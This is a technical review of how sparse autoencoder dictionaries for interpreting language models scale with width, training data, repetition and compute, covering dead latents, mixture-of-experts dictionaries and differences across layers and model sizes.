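Anthropic trained its dictionaries on each activation only once, so more training always meant more varied data. Koriagin and colleagues separated the amount of training from the variety of data because researchers often store activations on disk to train many dictionaries without rerunning the subject model. One activation of Llama-3.1 8B takes up 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion take up 9.5 TiB.

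For each dictionary width and number of training tokens, the researchers varied the share of activations that were unique, from all of them down to one in 128. At the lowest share, the dictionary trained on the same small sample 128 times. There were 96 runs in total, covering four widths, three token counts and eight shares.

A small sample limits what a dictionary can learn, because repeating the sample can't add a feature that is missing from it. If a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens and the tokens are independent, a sample of *U* tokens misses the feature with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, this probability is 37% with a sample of one million tokens and less than 0.01% with ten million. Tokens in real text are not independent, so Koriagin and colleagues use the formula only as motivation.

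The smallest samples lowered explained variance considerably. When trained on 128 million tokens but only a million unique activations, the dictionary with 64,000 latents had an explained variance of 0.586, compared with 0.665 at best. That was no better than the 0.587 reached by the dictionary with 32,000 latents on a sample of the same size. As the sample grew, explained variance rose quickly, then levelled off well before every activation was unique.

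### The data-constrained law

Koriagin and colleagues describe all 96 runs with one formula. They adapted it from work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues on language models that have to reuse their training text. With *n* again for the width, it is

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,n^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where EV is explained variance and $E_\infty$ is its ceiling. The second term is the loss from limited width and the third is the loss from limited data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, *A* = 0.328, α = 0.486, *B* = 0.440 and β = 0.477, with *n* in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions of activations.

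$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of fresh activations that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. If *U* activations are unique and the dictionary trains on *N* in total, it repeats each of them $R = N/U - 1$ times after the first pass. The formula assumes that the value of another pass decays exponentially with the number of repeats. Adding up the passes gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

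When the number of repeats, *R*, is small, repeated activations are nearly as useful as fresh ones. After $R^*$ repeats, one more pass is 37% as useful as the same amount of fresh data. For very large *R*, the effective number of activations can't exceed $(1 + R^*)$ times the number in the sample. $R^*$ is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

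With 1.28 billion training tokens, the formula gives:

| Unique activations | Passes | Effective number, 16,000 latents | EV lost | Effective number, 128,000 latents | EV lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 128 | 249 million | 0.017 | 90 million | 0.037 |
| 40 million | 32 | 737 million | 0.004 | 355 million | 0.012 |
| 160 million | 8 | 1.13 billion | 0.001 | 908 million | 0.003 |
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 1.28 billion | 0 | 1.28 billion | 0 |

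The losses are relative to training on fresh activations throughout. The fit has a typical error of 0.005, so the smallest losses may just reflect error in the fit.

The formula describes repetition fairly well, but it is a poor guide to balancing width against training length. Its data term doesn't depend on width when all the activations are fresh, so it predicts that cutting training from 1.28 billion tokens to 128 million lowers every dictionary's score by 0.029. The measured drop ranges from 0.014 for the narrowest dictionary to 0.047 for the widest. For 128,000 latents after 128 million tokens, the formula predicts 0.686, but the best run reached only 0.673. Anyone who used the formula to divide a small compute budget would probably choose too wide a dictionary and train it too briefly. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that it extrapolates less well to wide dictionaries with too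 little training.

The width exponent of −0.486 should also be treated with caution. It is far steeper than the −0.163 in the GPT-4 law at the same sparsity, but the four widths span only a factor of eight, which is too narrow a range to determine the exponent and the ceiling separately.

### How large does the sample have to be?

Koriagin and colleagues count a sample as large enough if its explained variance is within 0.005 of the best run at the same width and training length. At 1.28 billion training tokens, the smallest sufficient sample was 20 million activations for 16,000 latents, 40 million for 32,000, 80 million for 64,000 and 160 million for 128,000, or about 1,250 unique activations per latent at every width.

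The proportionality is less exact than it looks because the researchers only tested sample sizes that differ by factors of two. The real threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20 million for 16,000 latents and from 80 to 160 million for 128,000, so exponents from about 0.67 to 1.33 would fit. The low end is close to the 0.65 that Gao and colleagues found for total tokens on GPT-4, though that exponent describes a different quantity. The researchers' argument about the break would suggest an exponent near one if each latent needs a certain number of different examples.

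These samples reduce storage by a factor of 8 for the widest dictionary and 64 for the narrowest, which needs 153 GiB instead of 9.5 TiB. The factor of 64 overstates the saving, because the narrowest dictionary gained almost nothing from the second half of its training. It reaches nearly the same quality at 640 million tokens, so a fairer factor is 32.

A stricter tolerance reduces the saving. If the explained variance has to be within 0.0025 of the best run, the widest dictionary needs 160 million unique activations out of 640 million, only a fourfold saving. None of the 96 runs was repeated and there are no error bars, so a difference of 0.0025 may be partly noise.

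The levelling-off appears in every other setting the researchers tried, all with 32,000 latents. They tested layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. On layer 15 of Llama, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all needed 40 million unique activations out of 640 million. Dictionaries trained on Python code also needed 40 million, and those trained on mathematical text needed 80 million. The same curve shape fit the other layers and models once the researchers refitted its level. They changed the width only on layer 15 of Llama, so nobody knows whether other models need the same number of unique activations per latent.

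Repetition can also save compute, since the subject model needs to compute each unique activation only once. The saving approaches the storage factor if most of the compute goes to running the subject model, but is small if most goes to training the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

### Does reconstruction give the right answer?

The amount of data needed depends on the measure of quality. Koriagin and colleagues also had a language model describe what each latent responds to and tested the descriptions. To come close to its best score on this test, a dictionary needed a sample two to four times as large as the one needed for explained variance, although the score changed only modestly across all sample sizes. Probing accuracy, which measures how well a few latents can predict labels such as the topic of a text, hardly depended on sample size.

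Probing scores were just as insensitive to the total amount of training data in a separate test on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, described in chanind-goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* The test covered widths from 32,768 to 524,288 latents and 114 million to 909 million training tokens. The average score over 113 tasks stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is chance, and the differences were too small to detect with this benchmark.

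By contrast, when chanind-goodfire left first tokens, which have unusually long activations, out of the training data, the error on them grew relative to the error on ordinary tokens as training went on. At 32,768 latents, it was 8 times as large after 114 million training tokens and 147 times as large after 909 million. These runs stored the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits, which makes errors on such tokens much worse, so the figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary training. But they fit the argument about missing features, since a dictionary can't learn about activations missing from its training data, even with more data of the same kind.

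## What does it cost in compute to reach a given accuracy?

For sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-4, ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above the floor. According to the compute law that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2024, reducing the normalised MSE of a single layer to 0.15 would take almost half of GPT-4's pretraining compute, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. Faster code and dictionaries split into "experts" reduce the compute needed per latent, but OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2024 that finding every feature in a large model would take dictionaries far bigger than any they had trained.

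### The compute law

Unlike the joint law for width and sparsity, the compute law doesn't require the dictionaries to converge. It is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where *C* is the compute spent on training the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published that amount, so the law can't be turned into a number of operations.

The plot's compute axis is marked from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the dictionaries have roughly 10,000 to 10 million latents. Over this compute range, the error given by the law falls from 0.41 to 0.24, although the smallest dictionaries don't follow the trend. Because the exponent is close to zero, doubling the compute removes less than 6% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

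The law has no term for sparsity, and the plot doesn't show how many latents were active. That number matters a lot. In the joint law, for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents in total, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 512 cuts the error by about a third.

The curve also depends on training settings that hardly affect the error at convergence. Batch size and gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, both changed the curve substantially. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, far larger than in earlier work, so that many chips could work in parallel. Training with smaller batches might reach the same error with less total compute.

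*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls training for the lowest reconstruction error at a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute is a sensible target for a language model, because its users want its predictions. Users of a sparse autoencoder want the latents and usually don't need the reconstruction itself.

### Running the law backwards

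Solving for *C* gives the compute needed for a target error *L*:

$$C = \left(\frac{0.056}{L - 0.09}\right)^{1/0.084}$$

For a target of 0.20, the reducible part is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. Dividing 0.056 by 0.11 gives 0.509, and raising this to the power 11.9 (1/0.084) gives about 0.0003. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a power law that has no floor and meets the published curve at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

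| Target error | Reducible part | Compute needed, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Same, without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 1,700 | 1.0 |

Only the first two rows are within the fitted range. Reaching a target of 0.20 takes about 30 times the compute at the last mark on the axis, and reaching 0.12 takes more than a hundred million times the compute at that mark.

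The two curves differ by at most 2% between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's pretraining compute, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach an error of 0.12 differ by a factor of about 1,700. The column with the floor is the better guess because the floor improved the fit, but its estimates are sensitive to how the floor is rounded. Reaching 0.12 would take about 270 times GPT-4's pretraining compute with a floor of 0.085, and about 15,000 times with a floor of 0.095.

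There is also a conflict between the two GPT-4 laws. At a given sparsity, unlimited compute and unlimited width should lead to the same lowest error. The joint law has a floor of 0.20 at *k* = 32 and 0.16 at *k* = 512, and it would take an absurd *k* of about 360,000 to bring it down to 0.09. At least one of the floors must therefore be badly determined. If the joint law is closer to the truth, no amount of compute gets the error to 0.15 at these sparsities, and the last two rows of the table are meaningless. (Whether any floor is real is a separate dispute.)

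These figures are for one layer. If a model had 100 layers and each needed its own dictionary, training them all to an error of 0.20 would take about 3% of the pretraining compute, and training them to 0.15 would take about 44 times the pretraining compute.

### Where the compute goes

A training step consists of six main calculations: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input. Done naively, each one multiplies by a full matrix of *n* × *d* weights, which takes 2*nd* operations per token (a multiplication and an addition for every weight), for a total of 12*nd*. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, that is 1.2 billion operations per token. Training GPT-2 small itself takes about 0.7 billion per token, because it has 124 million parameters and training takes roughly six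 operations for each.

Most of this computation is multiplication by zero. The decoder only needs the directions of the *k* active latents, so with *k* = 32 out of 131,072 it can use just one in 4,096 of its weights. Inactive latents don't contribute to the gradients for the encoder, the decoder or the latents either, so those calculations can skip them too. For the bias, it is enough to sum the gradients over the whole batch and multiply the total by the encoder weights once.

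Gao and colleagues wrote kernels (low-level routines for the graphics processor) that exploit this sparsity. Only the encoder's forward pass stays dense, because it must still calculate a value for every latent. The compute required therefore falls from 12*nd* towards 2*nd*, up to a sixfold reduction.

The encoder then takes much of the remaining compute, and its outputs take much of the memory. With 16 million latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 2 trillion encoder outputs, and TopK discards nearly all of them. The researchers split their largest dictionary into 512 parts and had to exchange the highest values between parts to find the top *k* overall. They say a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at this scale.

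Kernels are a one-off saving, however, and the cost per token still grows in proportion to the width.

### Splitting the dictionary among experts

Both laboratories suggested weakening that link with a mixture of experts, a network made of many parts, called experts, in which each input passes through only a few. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a dictionary from small TopK autoencoders. A router, a single small matrix, scores the experts for each activation and sends the activation to the one with the highest score. Only that expert's encoder runs. Multiplying the expert's output by the router's probability for that expert lets gradients reach the router, and an extra loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally often.

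On layer 8 of GPT-2 small with *k* = 32, the Switch autoencoders could often match the error of an ordinary TopK dictionary with about a tenth of the compute. If the same saving held for GPT-4, it would apply at every error level. Reaching 0.15 would take 0.04 of the pretraining compute instead of 0.4, but halving the reducible error would still take 3,800 times as much compute. It is unclear whether the factor of ten would hold in a stricter comparison, because Mudide and colleagues trained for a fixed 100,000 steps, about 820 million tokens, whereas the GPT-4 law assumes the best training length for each compute budget.

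A Switch autoencoder saves compute but needs more latents than a TopK dictionary to reach the same error. With the total number of latents fixed, its error rises as experts are added. No grouping can put every pair of features that occur together in the same expert, so several experts have to learn the same feature. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the Switch autoencoder's latents had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK dictionary had none.

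They consider the loss of accuracy minor for the residual stream, where it shrank as the dictionaries grew. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in eight experts, explained variance fell from 0.961 to 0.955, so the error rose by about 15%, from 0.039 to 0.045. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2's layer 8, the error rose by 22%.

The largest saving they report is up to 128 times fewer operations per activation, for 24,576 latents in 128 experts. This leaves out the router. With *E* experts, the number of weights in use per token is

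$$d\left(E + \frac{2n}{E}\right)$$

where the first term is the router and the second is one expert. For 128 experts this comes to 512*d*, against 49,152*d* for the dense dictionary, so the saving is 96 times. Sparse kernels would reduce it further, because they help the dense dictionary more.

According to the formula, $\sqrt{2n}$ experts minimise the compute per token, which then grows with the square root of the width. A dictionary a thousand times as wide would need only about 32 times as much compute per token. But this requires far more experts than anyone in this comparison tried, and duplication gets worse as experts are added. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes a later design to reduce this duplication, with experts that are meant to be diverse and specialised.

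### What would full coverage cost?

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced its 16-million-latent dictionary, estimates that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features", but gives no calculation. The estimate comes right after the statement that running GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstructions reduces its performance to that of a model trained with about ten times less compute, so the main argument seems to be that 16 million latents were clearly not enough.

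The joint law gives little reason to think that such widths would fix the reconstruction error. At *k* = 32, it predicts an error of 0.25 with a billion latents and 0.22 with a trillion, and nearly all of that is a floor that adding latents can't reduce. These predictions extrapolate the law far beyond the range where it can be trusted, but they suggest that the reason to use billions of latents has to be the number of concepts to capture.

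Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic think it quite likely that their dictionaries contained orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has. They believe finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did, which they call untenable.

In the dictionaries trained for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a concept tended to have its own latent if it occurred more than about once every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents that are not dead. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each concept must also appear a fixed number of times during training for a latent to learn it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to *N*. Compute is proportional to width times tokens, so it would grow as *N*², and recovering concepts ten times rarer would take a hundred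 times as much compute.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, 100 layers and 10,000 dimensions, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear 10,000 times in its training data, so the model may well learn it. If a latent needs 1,000 examples to learn that concept, the dictionary has to train on a trillion tokens. Even with perfect sparse kernels, training a billion latents on one layer would then take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over three times the model's own training compute. Training a dictionary for every layer would take over 300 times the model's training compute. With a million latents and a billion tokens, a dictionary for one layer would take only a few millionths of it.

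This makes Anthropic's claim believable, but several of the assumptions could fail. Training data might grow more slowly than width. If the exponent of 0.65 for tokens to convergence held from a million latents to a billion, training the billion-latent dictionary would take about eleven times less compute than if data grew in proportion to width. Gao and colleagues, however, expect the 0.65 trend to break. Templeton and colleagues hope that methods using gradient information could learn rare features from fewer examples.

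A concept may not need its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If models represent most rare concepts as combinations like this, a much smaller dictionary could cover them.

Routing could change the answer even more. In the invented model, training a billion latents split among about 45,000 experts would take roughly 0.1% of the model's training compute for each layer, or 9% for all 100 layers. Running the model to produce the trillion activations would then be a noticeable part of the total compute, at about 3%. These figures assume that tens of thousands of experts work as well as one dense dictionary, which the duplication results make doubtful.

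It is also unclear how many dictionaries are needed to cover every layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained 256 for Llama-3.1 8B, with two widths at each of four places in each of 32 layers. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream probably share many features, so training a separate dictionary at every point may repeat a lot of work. But Templeton and colleagues suspect that some features are spread over several layers, and a dictionary trained on one layer might miss these however wide it is.

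The weakest assumption may be that there is a fixed number of features to find. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of that number and doubt whether "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem. If wider dictionaries keep dividing concepts into finer ones, the compute required depends on how finely researchers choose to divide them.

Anthropic's estimate also includes only live latents, although dead latents use compute too. Because so many latents were dead in the widest Sonnet dictionary, its encoder did almost three times as much computation as the live ones required.

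## Why do latents die in large dictionaries, and how does that change the curves?

A latent that never activates is called dead. It gets no gradient, so training can't easily repair it, and wider dictionaries tend to have a larger share of dead latents. In the three dictionaries that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the dead share rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 65% at 34 million. OpenAI kept it to 7% at 16 million with better starting weights and an extra loss term. If only live latents reduce the error, dead latents make the Sonnet dictionaries' curve of error against width about 30% shallower. The curve stays almost straight, though, so this effect can't be detected from how well a straight line fits.

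### Why a dead latent stays dead

When a latent's activation is zero, the reconstruction error gives no gradient to its encoder weights or decoder direction. A small change to the encoder weights leaves the activation at zero, and a change to the decoder direction has no effect because that direction is multiplied by zero. In a ReLU dictionary, this happens to any latent whose encoder output is negative on every token. In a TopK dictionary, it also happens to latents with positive outputs that are never among the *k* largest.

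In February 2024, Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty for killing latents before they acquire a useful direction. The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that don't yet reduce the error enough to offset it. TopK has no such penalty, but training still reduces the activation of a latent whose direction makes the error worse.

Wider dictionaries add to the problem because their average latent activates less often. With *k* = 32, the average latent activates about 2,400 times in ten million tokens if there are 131,072 latents, but only 19 times if there are 16 million. Some latents activate far more often than others, so many may never activate in that sample. A smaller *k* has a similar effect. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that 4% of latents were dead at *k* = 256, 14% at *k* = 128 and 29% at *k* = 64, in dictionaries of 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings for medical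 search.

The published rates vary widely:

| Subject model | Latents | Remedies | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | starting weights | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | starting weights | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | starting weights | 65% |
| GPT-2 small, *k* = 32 | 2 million | none | up to 90% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | starting weights and auxiliary loss | 7% |
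| Qwen3-8B, three layers | 16,384 | no auxiliary loss | 61–83% |

The Qwen figures, from *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), show that most latents can die even in a narrow dictionary. With the auxiliary loss, dictionaries four times as wide had almost no dead latents.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left less than 1% of latents dead. The published results are for 131,072 latents on small models, although the team said it had trained dictionaries with single-digit millions of latents without issues. A month later, Templeton and colleagues used this recipe on Sonnet and found 35% dead at 4 million latents. Both counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over ten million tokens. A low share of dead latents on small models evidently doesn't guarantee a low share on a large one, and neither publication explains the difference.

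### The remedies of 2023 and 2024

Both laboratories start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads along the direction in which it writes. The two sets of weights can then drift apart during training. To see why this helps, take a single active latent with activation *z* and a decoder direction *w* of length one. Adding it to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error by

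$$z^2 - 2z\,(w \cdot x)$$

If the encoder projects *x* onto *w*, then *z* = *w* · *x* and the latent always reduces the error by *z*². If it projects *x* onto an unrelated direction, *w* · *x* is zero on average, so the latent adds *z*² to the error on average and training immediately starts to suppress it.

Resampling gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training, pointing them towards inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Anthropic used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), and Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in their ReLU baselines. In January 2024, however, Anthropic reported that very large dictionaries could easily have more than half their latents dead despite resampling.

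The same update introduced ghost gradients, which give dead latents a training signal at every step. After the normal forward pass, a second pass uses only latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential and its slope are positive everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative encoder output gets a gradient. The method scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the error left by the normal pass, then measures how far the scaled output is from that error. It rescales the result to match the main reconstruction loss and adds it to the loss.

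Ghost gradients roughly double the compute. They can still be worthwhile if more than half the latents would otherwise die, because a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost gradients takes about the same compute and has at least as many live latents. In February, however, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients made little difference on larger models. It also reported a bug that had applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. By April the team had dropped both ghost gradients and resampling because neither improved the loss under its new training recipe.

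OpenAI's auxiliary loss, AuxK, is a cheaper relative of ghost gradients. During training, Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead after 10 million silent tokens. They take the flagged latents with the highest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and train these to reconstruct what the live latents missed:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}$$

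$z_{\text{dead}}$ holds the outputs of the selected dead latents, and α is usually 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already calculated an output for every latent. When the researchers used the auxiliary loss, the transposed encoder or both in tests with 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to using both together.

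AuxK usually applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative encoder outputs still get no gradient. Ghost gradients avoid this problem. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a leaky version that gives these latents some gradient, but its only evidence that this works is a small synthetic test.

### Later remedies

Anthropic's January 2025 update changed the starting weights again, this time for JumpReLU dictionaries. It sets each latent's encoder bias from a sample of data so that the latent activates on a fraction 10,000/*n* of inputs. About 10,000 latents are then active on each input at first, whatever the width. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, each would at first activate about 3,000 times in 10 million tokens. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by *d*/*n*, and the sparsity penalty rises from zero over the whole run. Another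 small penalty, on latents that don't activate, gives them a gradient. Anthropic calls this penalty extremely helpful against dead latents but doesn't report what share of latents die, so outside readers can't tell how well the recipe prevents them at large widths.

Some latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces this to activations with a large mean. For example, one of the activation's numbers might always be about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 on that number gets +10 from it on every token and always activates, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates.

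They measure the problem with γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The predicted share of latents dead at the start is

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. For ReLU, *t* is zero, so the share can't exceed 50%. For TopK, $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$, which grows with the width. At γ = 5 and *k* = 32, the formula gives about 340 live latents out of 16,384 and about 840 out of a million. A dictionary 64 times as wide thus starts with only 2.4 times as many live latents.

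Many of these latents recover. In a TopK dictionary, some enter the top *k* once the outputs of other latents shrink. Latents whose outputs are negative on every input recover only after the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ has learned the mean, which takes longer the larger the mean is. In synthetic tests, recovery took a few hundred thousand steps at low γ, but at γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK doesn't make the bias learn faster. Starting the bias at the mean removes this delay, and on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, it cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

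This probably matters less for the dictionaries behind the main scaling laws. Gao and colleagues already started the bias at the geometric median, a robust kind of average. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried, and the worst cases were in protein and vision models.

The best results by width come from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents on the attention output of the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Attention outputs vary mostly within a subspace of the activation space. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry much of the variation, is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Randomly chosen latents therefore point partly in directions along which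 the outputs vary little.

Wang and colleagues project the starting weights onto the directions in which activations vary most. They also replace the Adam optimiser with SparseAdam. Adam updates weights using a running average of past gradients, so it keeps moving a latent after the latent has stopped activating, whereas SparseAdam only updates weights with a non-zero gradient. Together, the changes cut the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1% at 1 million latents and gave the lowest error at large widths. The researchers expect the projection to help only marginally where activations already fill most of their dimensions, as activations in the residual stream usually do.

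### What dead latents do to a scaling curve

The table below shows how a scaling curve for the Sonnet dictionaries would change if width counted only live latents (effective width) instead of all latents (nominal width). It uses the exponent of −0.163 from the GPT-4 joint law at *k* = 32, because Anthropic published no such law for Sonnet. The last two columns give reducible error relative to that of the narrowest dictionary.

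| Latents | Live latents | Reducible error if all were live | Reducible error from live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.03 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.19 million | 2.73 million | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 33.6 million | 11.7 million | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only 11 times as many live ones. It therefore reduces the reducible error by a third, instead of the 43% expected if the number of live latents had also grown 32-fold. Fitting this error against nominal width would give an exponent of about −0.11, which implies that halving the error takes 430 times as many latents, when it actually takes 71 times as many live ones.

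The curve would also be close to a straight line on log-log axes, because live width grows as about the 0.70 power of nominal width in both steps. This is partly luck, since the dead shares are rough figures and there are only three of them. If the dead share rose fast enough to stop the live width from growing, the curve would level off and look as if it had reached a floor.

OpenAI's 7% matters much less. At the same exponent, losing 7% of the latents raises the reducible error by only about 1%.

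*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that the sparsest dictionaries took much longer to eliminate their dead latents, especially when they were wide, and some never eliminated them all. The paper says this could explain why width had no measurable effect on the error of the sparser dictionaries.

Wang and colleagues found that the usefulness of live latents depends on the training method, so plotting error against the number of live latents doesn't fully correct for dead ones. At the same number of live latents, AuxK gave the highest error of the methods compared. At the largest widths, AuxK left fewer latents dead than the projected starting weights did on their own but had higher error, so many of the latents it revived apparently contributed little to reconstruction.

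Simon and colleagues found something similar on ESM3, a protein model. A dictionary of 2,048 latents with the mean removed matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one of 8,192 latents without mean removal matched 73. If about 75% of the wider dictionary's latents were dead, as in the main run on the same layer, then both dictionaries had about 2,000 live latents, but those in the wider one were less useful.

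### Dead, or just rare?

The usual test counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in 10 million tokens, so a latent for a very rare feature can fail by chance. If occurrences are independent, a latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of failing, and one that averages three activations has a 5% chance.

This matters most for wide dictionaries, because they are meant to capture rare features. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, the rarest concepts that a dictionary with 12 million live latents tends to capture occur about once in 12 million tokens. A latent for such a concept would fail the test 43% of the time. Some of the 65% counted as dead may therefore be working latents, but nobody has published a longer test that would show how many.

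With AuxK, the threshold for calling a latent dead also affects training. A latent that activates less than once in 10 million tokens is repeatedly flagged as dead, and the auxiliary loss then trains it on the remaining reconstruction error, which may be unrelated to its rare feature. For this reason, Gao and colleagues describe one activation in 10 million tokens as in some sense the minimum frequency, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow rarer latents to survive.

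A longer test wouldn't settle the matter, because a latent that activates very rarely may still be useless. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data with known features, some latents that counted as dead over a million samples did activate occasionally. The paper interprets these latents as a sign that training got stuck in a poor solution. Anthropic's early wide dictionaries also had a large cluster of latents that activated very rarely and had no obvious meaning. Distinguishing these from latents for rare features requires checking what the activating inputs have in common, which is hard when a latent has activated only two or three times.

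The share of dead latents is hard to compare across papers because the thresholds differ so much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests counting latents as dead if they activate on fewer than 0.01% of inputs, but says the threshold should depend on the setting. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with *k* = 32, the average latent activates on about 0.0002% of tokens, so nearly the whole dictionary would count as dead under this threshold.

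## Do larger subject models and different layers scale differently?

Scaling differs with both the size of the subject model and the layer. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 tests on the GPT-4 family, larger subject models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and extra width reduced the error more slowly. Zaher and colleagues found in 2026 that layers within a single model also differ. Using four times as many latents reduces the error by 27% at one layer of Gemma 2 2B but by only 15% at another. They link such differences to the shape of the activations, which is more curved at some layers than at others. The statistical link is strong, but it is based on two models from one family.

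### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. Dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their scaling exponents were closer to zero.

If the larger model has a worse exponent, the gap between the numbers of latents the two models need grows as the target error falls. Suppose a small model needs 10,000 latents for an error of 0.40 and a large one needs 20,000, with exponents of −0.20 and −0.16 and no error floor. Reaching an error of 0.20 then takes 320,000 latents for the small model and about 1.5 million for the large one, so the gap grows from twofold to almost fivefold.

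GPT-2 small fits the pattern. Its exponent of about −0.26 means that halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents, compared with 71 times for GPT-4 at *k* = 32. But GPT-2 small differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides size, and the two models' dictionaries come from slightly different relative depths.

The text of the OpenAI paper gives no parameter counts, activation dimensions or exponents for the GPT-4 series. Other researchers therefore know the direction of the effect but not how much wider a dictionary must be when the subject model doubles in size.

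The fixed *k* may explain part of the result. A larger model probably represents more features on each token, so 32 latents would cover a smaller share of them. In the joint law for GPT-4, raising *k* from 32 to 64 changes the exponent from −0.163 to −0.192, so letting *k* grow with the model might offset some of the decline. The comparison can't distinguish between having more features in total and using more of them at once.

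### Layers and token positions in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, the normalised error on the residual stream is lowest at early layers, rises through the network and drops at the very end. For the vectors that individual attention and MLP layers add to the stream, the error peaks around layer 6 of 12.

Dictionaries trained on early layers reach the lowest error but take noticeably more tokens to converge, so using the same number of tokens at every layer would leave some dictionaries closer to convergence than others. The best learning rate also varies between layers, but only within a factor of two.

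The layer with the lowest error isn't necessarily the best one to study. With 32,768 latents and *k* = 32, Gao and colleagues found that latents from early layers were easier to explain as simple token patterns, while those from later layers matched more of the features the researchers expected to find. Their early dictionaries for the last layer looked worse than those for layer 8, so they used layer 8 for their main experiments.

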